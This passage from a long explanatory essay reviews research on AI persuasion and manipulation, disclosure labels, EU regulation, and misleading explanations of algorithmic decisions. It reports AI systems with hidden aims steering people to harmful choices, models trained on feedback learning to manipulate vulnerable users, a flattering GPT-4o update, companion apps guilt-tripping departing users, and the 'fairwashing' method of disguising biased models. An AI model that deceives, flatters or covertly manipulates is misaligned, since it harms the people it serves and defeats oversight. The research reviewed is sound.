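Selecting replies applies the five-step loop to conversation. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

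More persuasive models were usually less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to give information, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims. The models argued openly, so the study shows persuasion rather than manipulation. But a deployer who used a more persuasive setting knowing that it produced more falsehoods would come close to the indifference to reasons that Klenk calls manipulation.

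An earlier experiment seemed to show that personalisation matters much more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age and education. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If 30 in 100 would have moved towards a human opponent, that means about 44 in 100 would move towards GPT-4. (The version published in 2025, with 900 participants, gave almost the same figure.)

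Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This doesn't show that personalisation made the difference, because a significant result and a non-significant one don't necessarily differ from each other. The headline figure compares personalised GPT-4 with humans, not with GPT-4 without the information. The 2025 experiments tested the effect of personalisation directly and with far more people, so the small effect they found is the better estimate for political arguments. Both studies found persuasion, and both tested tailoring to who people were and what they believed. Neither tested sending a message when someone was upset, as the betting app does, so they provide little evidence of how well that works.

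People may also be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them talked to a language model, but the researchers told some that it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

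### AI against professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Participants exchanged text messages about British policies with either a language model or a human, without being told which. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and helped choose the issues. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

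| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached ones. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where long replies can't be delivered instantly.

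Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The researchers told the models to inform people, so this is mainly a study of persuasion, but it shows that readers would have little protection against a persuader who chose to lie.

In a separate experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

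Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The best strategy combined several techniques, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they did nothing.

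Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. The techniques used to persuade them can easily become manipulative, and the result suggests that a company selling something people already like has little need to change their minds. The man with the betting app already wants to bet, so the company only needs him to act on that desire at the wrong moment.

### Assistants with hidden aims

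*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulation directly by having 233 people discuss imaginary problems with GPT-4o, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker whose subscription eventually cost more than the person's budget. Participants rated the options before and after a discussion of at least ten turns.

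One group had a neutral assistant. In another, the researchers secretly promised the assistant 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. In financial problems, people with this assistant switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which doesn't change the conclusion. In emotional problems the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third group's assistant also had a list of psychological tactics, but it was no more effective at steering people. More than three quarters of the people in both manipulated groups still described their assistant as helpful.

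This counts as manipulation on any of the main accounts, because the assistants hid their aim and steered people towards worse choices. The size of the effect is less certain. Participants didn't spend their own money, and people may give up an imaginary product more easily than a real one. The products were also unnamed, so participants had little to judge them by except the description and the assistant's advice.

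In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make it. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief. A deployer who lets a model lie to spread a false belief is plainly manipulating people, but these results suggest that the deployer's instructions and the developer's safeguards make a large difference to how well this works.

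*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measured manipulative methods separately from their effects. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Gemini 3 Pro tried to push participants towards one side of a policy debate, one of two investments or one of two food supplements. For some participants, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. For others, it had the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

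In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or fear. The second model, which had not been told to manipulate, used one in 8.8% of its replies. Yet the two models were about equally good at changing opinions about policy, and both usually did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and attacks on other groups with more, but this doesn't show that the tactics caused the difference. Across subjects, the models were most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the second model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

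The experiments therefore show that a model may attempt manipulation when given only a goal, but they don't show that manipulation caused the changes in belief. Both models could also offer ordinary arguments, which may have caused most of those changes.

### Flattery and pressure that nobody designed

A model can also acquire a goal in training, as the imagined chatbot did when it learned to flatter. In a real case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had not intended this, and partly blamed a change that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

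Training on feedback could have worse effects on vulnerable people. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users would reward manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might easily miss this. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

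Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to train for engagement. Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, reported in 2023 that conversations grew up to 70% longer when it selected replies that a model predicted users would find engaging. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six such apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps used emotional pressure in 37.4% of their replies on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did.

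The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. They could then leave or keep chatting.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages the person then sent | Seconds the person stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea that it exists only for the person | 0.93 | 42 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
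| A complaint that the person hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Of 250 people who kept writing after one of the manipulative replies, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely. The replies fit most accounts of manipulation, and the plea is much like Mike's guilt trip. Their effects are large relative to a polite farewell, but even the most effective reply kept people for only about 80 seconds longer.

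It is unclear whether anyone at the companies planned this behaviour. It appeared after only four exchanges, so it was probably normal for the apps, but it could have come from written instructions, training for engagement, or romantic fiction in the models' training data. Some of it may also be bad for business. In another experiment, people who received manipulative replies were more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion was needy or controlling. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid crude pressure, but less reason to stop companions from hinting that they have one more thing to say, which was the tactic that kept people longest.

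### Whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life

Most of these experiments paid people to complete a conversation. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He accepts that AI makes persuasion cheaper, but the saving is modest once the cost of reaching people is included. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

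Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, based on the lack of visible results. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat expert persuaders in experiments, but he finds no evidence that these models are persuading people on a comparable scale in the real world.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

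The best test of Simon's doubt came almost three months after his article. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

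Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the question, the estimated changes in the vote would have been 1 and 21 percentage points. The main obstacle to hidden persuasion was the lack of chances to raise the subject. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the users with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Such covert influence is manipulation if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, and it worked much better when people were already discussing the subject.

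Small effects can still matter across a large population, as Benn and Lazar argue. A shift of one person in 200, or 5,000 per million, could decide a close election but would be hard to see in opinion polls. The lack of visible results that Tadepalli describes is therefore good evidence against huge effects but weak evidence against small ones. The hidden chatbot's estimated 1-point change in the vote would equal 10,000 people per million, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

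Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If open conversations change 21 votes in 100 but only 2% of people have one, they change 4,200 votes per million people. If the effect then fades to about a seventh, as it did over ten months in the comparison with professional persuaders, about 600 of those changes remain. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, so their effects may partly cancel out.

Simon's argument is therefore strong for political persuasion, where most people would rather be doing something else, but weaker for companies that already have people's attention. A companion app's users have come to talk, and the man with the betting app has it on his phone wherever he goes. The betting company needs only one tap within the next twenty minutes, so the effect doesn't have to last. If the company withholds free bets from a random group of customers to improve its model, it can use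 its own records to measure how well the bets work, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

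## Whether disclosure protects people from manipulation

The betting company knows why it sends free bets to customers who have just lost, and the man with the app does not. An obvious remedy is to make the company tell him. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Manipulation works because people can't see how someone is influencing them.
2. Disclosure lets them see it.
3. Therefore, disclosure ends manipulation, or at least weakens it.

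The first premise depends on the account of manipulation as hidden influence, which makes it true by definition, so the conclusion is less reassuring than it looks. If the man reads an honest notice about the offer and accepts it anyway because he is desperate to win his money back, the company hasn't manipulated him on this account, but it has still profited from the same weakness. The rival accounts allow for open manipulation, such as Mike's guilt trip, and on those accounts disclosure may change nothing.

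Susser and colleagues, who defend the hidden-influence account, don't think a notice is enough either. They argue that people would need to know who is manipulating them, by what strategy and why. A short notice leaves most of this out, but a thorough one overwhelms readers. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on what the notice includes. Experimenters have tried telling people that a machine wrote the message, that someone tailored it to them, and what the sender wants.

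### Labels that identify AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that publish deepfakes must label them.

Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from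 −1.73 to 1.96.

Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when the arguments had an AI label. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so a change in opinion is the better measure of persuasion.

The closest test of Article 50 took place in the week before it began to apply. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a language model that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The results rule out any labelling effect of more than 3.7 points.

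The label failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Users of the chatbot that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed to argue about basic income also knew it was an AI, but they didn't know that someone had given it an opinion to promote. Article 50 does not require companies to tell chatbot users about such instructions.

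Labels can still be useful. Someone confiding in a companion app may want to know that it is a machine, whether or not this changes any opinion. Labels may also have more effect on social media posts, where it is harder to guess whether a machine wrote them.

### Warnings about tailored messages

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a warning about advertisements matched to the reader's personality. They chose people who scored high or low on openness to experience and showed each of them 15 real British political advertisements, ten of which matched the person's personality. Before five of those ten, a pop-up warned that the advertisement seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to the reader. Participants rated how persuasive they found each advertisement from 1 to 5.

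| Participants | Not matched | Matched | Matched, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The matched advertisements remained more persuasive even with a warning. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no practically meaningful effect, but their test was lenient. They treated effects within 0.126 points of zero as negligible, although matching added only 0.149 points in the second study. Even allowing for the margin of error, a warning could have removed about two fifths of that advantage and still been classed as having no meaningful effect. In the third study, the warning removed more than a third of the advantage, a reduction that was barely statistically significant. The results therefore show that such warnings don't eliminate the advantage of targeting, but they don't show that the warnings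 are useless.

The wording may also have weakened the warning, because some people may have taken the statement that an advertisement suited them as a recommendation. And the participants knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had answered willingly, so they had less reason to resent the targeting than people whom a company has profiled without asking.

Training people to recognise targeted advertisements had looked promising. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2021) reports experiments with 828 people, in which those who first reflected on their own personality became up to 26 percentage points better at identifying advertisements aimed at them. Just reading a description of the personality trait did not help. But the experiments did not measure whether people resisted the advertisements, and the later pop-up studies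 show that detection and resistance can differ widely.

### Disclosing what the sender wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group of participants more than a label by showing them the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, half as much as that of participants who received no disclosure. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, although they were not significantly angrier.

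All three groups had heard that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without the disclosure could have guessed that it was meant to persuade them. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may therefore have mattered more than learning the goal itself. The experiment can't settle this, because participants saw all the instructions together.

A general warning can work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants received a warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model instructed to change their views on housing or another political subject. The warnings reduced the change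 in opinion by 48.1% on average (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take made no significant difference.

When the results are pooled and measured in points, the warnings reduced the change by only about 2 points out of 100, because the conversations had not moved people very far. The result is still encouraging because a school or a phone manufacturer could give the general warning without the deployer's cooperation. A disclosure of instructions protects people only if the deployer reports them honestly, and a deployer who means to manipulate has a strong reason not to.

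Neither experiment shows that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The chatbot in the British study had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the influence that disclosure removed may have been legitimate. In the first American experiment, some models used facts and others appealed to emotion, but the reduction in influence did not differ significantly across any of the conditions tested, as would be expected if people discounted whatever the machine told them. A warning that halves the influence of every chatbot protects people from the dishonest ones, but it also makes an accurate chatbot less able to correct a false belief. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the damage may be limited.

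The effect may also fade as people get used to the warnings. Nobody in these experiments saw a warning more than once or had the kind of long relationship with the chatbot that users of companion apps have.

### Nudges that announce themselves

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, disclosure should weaken them. Researchers have tested this many times, for example by adding a message to a form saying that an option was preselected to get more people to choose it.

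Such messages don't appear to weaken nudges. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Nudges with an explanation changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This gain is doubtful because it disappeared in some corrections for publication bias and in comparisons limited to studies with a no-nudge group. But the analysis found no sign of the loss that Bovens predicted.

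These results suggest that disclosing an influence doesn't end it, and that many nudges never depended on being hidden. Even after an explanation, a preselected option still saves effort and may still look like a recommendation. A government that wants more organ donors can therefore be open about its default without losing registrations, but the results are discouraging for anyone who hoped that openness would free people from the influence of defaults.

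The evidence covers a narrow range of influences. About 88% of the results concern preselected options, and only two experiments took place outside a laboratory or an online study. None resembles the situation of a customer who is offered a free bet late at night, has just lost money, and has twenty minutes to decide.

A notice would probably have the least effect at such a moment, because the man may understand that the company wants him to keep betting and still be tempted. Philip Newall and colleagues reported in 2022 that the British gambling industry's slogan "When the fun stops, stop" did not reduce betting in an online roulette experiment. The slogan contained no information about how a company selects its customers, so an honest notice might do better. But the experiment tested a gambling warning on people while they were gambling, so it is more relevant to the free bet than experiments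 on political opinions are.

### What advertisement notices leave out

Many social networks let users click on an advertisement to find out why they are seeing it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks and marketplaces. It requires online platforms to label each advertisement as such, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main criteria that determined who would see it.

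A notice can meet some of these aims and still mislead. In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues bought advertisements on Facebook and compared the criteria they had selected with the explanations that recipients saw. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, Facebook gave at most one criterion, and it seemed to choose the one shared by the most users. An advertiser looking for people interested in payday loans could have added an interest in smartphones, and Facebook would have told recipients only about the smartphones. Facebook has since changed its notices.

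A complete list of the advertiser's criteria would still omit the platform's own choices. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues advertised timber industry and supermarket cashier jobs, and asked Facebook to show both sets of advertisements to the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience that saw the timber jobs was 90% men and the audience that saw the cashier jobs was 85% women. Facebook's software had predicted who within the requested audience would respond and shown them the advertisements. A notice listing the advertiser's criteria would have been accurate for every recipient, but would have revealed nothing about this selection.

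The betting company could truthfully tell the man using its app, "You are seeing this because you are a customer interested in football." That explanation would leave out his recent loss, the company's prediction that he would bet again and the number it was trying to maximise.

### What only outsiders can see

No recipient of a job advertisement could have discovered that it was delivered unevenly to men and women, because each saw only their own screen. The researchers found the imbalance by examining thousands of deliveries together. Regulators can do the same with a betting company. Suppose its customers spend 10% of their time in the app during the half hour after a loss, but receive 60% of their free bets then. Regulators would see this pattern clearly in the company's records, while each customer would see only a handful of offers that might have arrived by chance.

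Disclosure to outsiders can't help a user decide in the moment, as a notice on a phone might, but it can give a regulator the evidence to stop a manipulative practice. In *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021) concluded from experiments that labels for users may be less effective than regulators imagine and should not be the central transparency measure.

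The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, each for a year after its last appearance. The archive must show each advertisement, who paid for it, how many people it reached and the main criteria used to target or exclude people. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to demand unpublished data from these companies to study risks to society, such as harm to elections or to children.

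In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, partly because its advertisement archive was inadequate and it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. An archive alone does not make a company accountable, but here the law imposed a specific duty and the Commission had the power to punish X for breaching it.

Much personalised influence falls outside these archives. They show what an advertiser sent and roughly to whom, but not when each person received it or what mood they were in. They also don't include private conversations with chatbots. A betting app that sends offers to its own customers is not an online platform under the DSA, so a gambling regulator would need its own powers to demand records of those offers.

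### What the AI Act forbids

The EU has not relied on disclosure alone. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative systems outright. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
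- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. The ban therefore doesn't depend on the hidden-influence account, and a company can't escape it simply by announcing what it is doing.

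The manipulation also doesn't have to be intentional. The Commission's guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by exploiting human feedback, as the flattering chatbot did. If the manipulation is incidental, the company can defend itself by showing that it took proper precautions against likely harm.

The late-night free bet would probably meet the second condition, because the guidelines count techniques that exploit "situational factors" as manipulative, and a recent loss is one. The company's own experiments might help establish the third by showing how many customers bet because of the offer. The hardest condition to meet is significant harm. The Act's preamble covers financial harm and harm that builds up over time, so a regulator would have a good case if the offers kept a man with a gambling problem from stopping. But if they led him to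 place five extra ten-euro bets over a season, the harm would hardly be significant.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the guidelines as requiring material and significant effects on individuals in each case. On that reading, the ban has a serious gap for small effects on many people. A system that costs a million people ten euros each could escape it, although the total loss would be ten million euros.

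A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. It also requires a substantial distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The guidelines' examples include an AI toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and software that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory loans. Misery after a lost bet is not one of the listed weaknesses, so the man would usually have to rely on the first ban.

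National authorities enforce both bans, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, so the courts may interpret the bans differently.

Ordinary consumer law requires less proof. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that an authority only has to show that an unfair commercial practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision. But that standard works poorly for messages aimed at one individual, the same weakness Willis identified in tests based on a reasonable person.

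### Limits on data, targeting and design

Some remedies would protect people who never read a notice and wouldn't require a regulator to prove significant harm. Susser and colleagues recommend restricting the collection of personal data, because a company can't exploit weaknesses it doesn't know about. They also question whether personalised services are worth the surveillance they require. A betting company has to record losses to settle its customers' accounts, but a law could ban it from using those records in marketing.

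The EU already limits targeting in some areas. The DSA forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, or to show children any advertisement based on profiling. A separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, allows targeting only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to let advertisers use for that purpose. It also requires disclosure of each political advertisement's sponsor and how its targeting works. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. This ended targeted political advertising on their services, but it also took away a cheap way for small parties to reach voters.

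Advertisers can get around a ban on particular data by using other data that reveal the same thing. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), personality targeting worked this way in the experiment by Matz and colleagues, who used likes in place of personality scores. If a betting company is barred from using records of losses, its software might learn to respond to rapid logins after a match instead.

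Rules about design avoid part of this problem by regulating what reaches the customer. The DSA forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, although the ban excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. More specific rules are easier to apply. A law could forbid companion apps to make emotional appeals to people who try to leave, or forbid betting companies to send any offer within 24 hours of a loss. An inspector could check either rule from the company's logs, without having to establish what the company intended or what the customer understood.

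Such rules would also deny the free bet to customers who would have enjoyed it and stopped there, and a general ban on timing messages by people's habits would end the health service's tablet reminders too. This is a reason to write the rules for particular industries. Susser and colleagues point out that people already accept more outside influence when they shop than when they vote. Gambling is a clear candidate for stricter treatment because the company gains when its customers lose.

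## How explanations can themselves manipulate

If a law made the betting company explain its late-night offers, the company would write the explanations, and it could design them as carefully as it designs the offers. The same goes for the bank. An explanation is a message from a deployer to someone whose behaviour the deployer may want to influence, and it can persuade that person without telling them anything useful. Four kinds could mislead the woman whom the bank refused:

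- An empty explanation. The bank writes that its software compared her application with its lending criteria and found that she did not meet them.
- A false explanation. The bank blames her income, although her income made no difference.
- A selective explanation. Everything the bank tells her is true, but it leaves out whatever would embarrass it or cost it money.
- An honest explanation that misleads by accident. The bank sends her an accurate chart, and its technical appearance convinces her that the software must be reliable.

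### Why an empty explanation can persuade

People who can give reasons usually know what they are doing, so merely giving a reason suggests competence. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%. With 20 pages, however, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason (24% in both cases), while saying they were in a rush still helped (42%). People seem to examine a reason more closely when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

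In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a small laboratory study of an app that recommended meals. Some participants received "placebic" explanations, which looked like reasons but contained no information. They reported about as much trust as people who received real explanations. Ehsan and Riedl warn in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) that companies could deliberately use such explanations to win trust and hide harm.

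Participants in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues often didn't make the effort to check an explanation. Someone who doesn't check the content can still notice that an explanation is long, detailed or full of numbers, and may judge the system by that.

### More information, more trust in a biased model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested this with an indefensible model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which Americans take to become lawyers. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. On records of people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997, it was right 93.7% of the time.

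A model that passed everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. By failing the Black men, the model makes 11 fewer correct predictions per 1,000 candidates than if it had passed everyone. It gains a correct prediction for each Black man who really failed and loses one for each who really passed, so it is wrong about most of the people it fails.

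The researchers asked 83 people to each judge whether eight candidates would pass. All participants saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had built the model. One group of 28 saw nothing else. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of three similar candidates.

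All this information was accurate, but the researchers had chosen it to conceal how the model worked. The charts covered every fact in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The researchers showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, because the predictions might have revealed that the model failed every Black man.

People with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of their errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also reported more trust than the people with the least information. Both groups that saw extra information rated the model's fairness across races 4.8 out of 7, while the group with the least information rated it 3.9. The groups' ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

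In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

These effect sizes are uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people. The researchers also added several kinds of information together, so the results don't show which kind was most persuasive. No group received a good explanation, such as one saying that the model used only race and gender.

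### Explanations that hide what a model uses

An earlier experiment did include an honest explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani (*How do I fool you?*, 2019) built a model that used race and gender to advise judges on which defendants to release on bail. They showed 41 law students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and asked whether the students would trust the model enough to deploy it.

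| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with relevant criminal history but without race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The explanation that persuaded 88% of its readers matched the model's answer for 98.2% of defendants. Researchers call this agreement fidelity, and it is easy to mistake for faithfulness.

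Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. Suppose a model refuses loans to everyone from one ethnic group, and the only people living in a certain district, according to the bank's records, are the members of that group, all of whom live there. The explanation "it refuses people from that district" predicts every decision correctly, although the model never uses addresses.

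A company could generate such explanations automatically. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use their title for the practice of making a model look fairer than it is. Their program searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model while treating groups more equally. It looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

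Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different answers, and unfairness is the gap between two groups' approval rates. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and λ keeps the list short.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A rule list copies the model except that it refuses five of the approved men and approves five more women. It matches 190 of the model's 200 decisions, a fidelity of 95%, but shows a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. An auditor who examined only the list would be misled about the gap, which counting the lender's actual approvals would reveal. On two real datasets, about income and re-arrest, Aïvodji and colleagues found rule lists that imitated the model closely and were considerably less unfair.

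### False explanations from language models

Language models can also write false explanations of claims about the world. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 Americans rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict on each headline, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and could change their rating. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict written by GPT-3.

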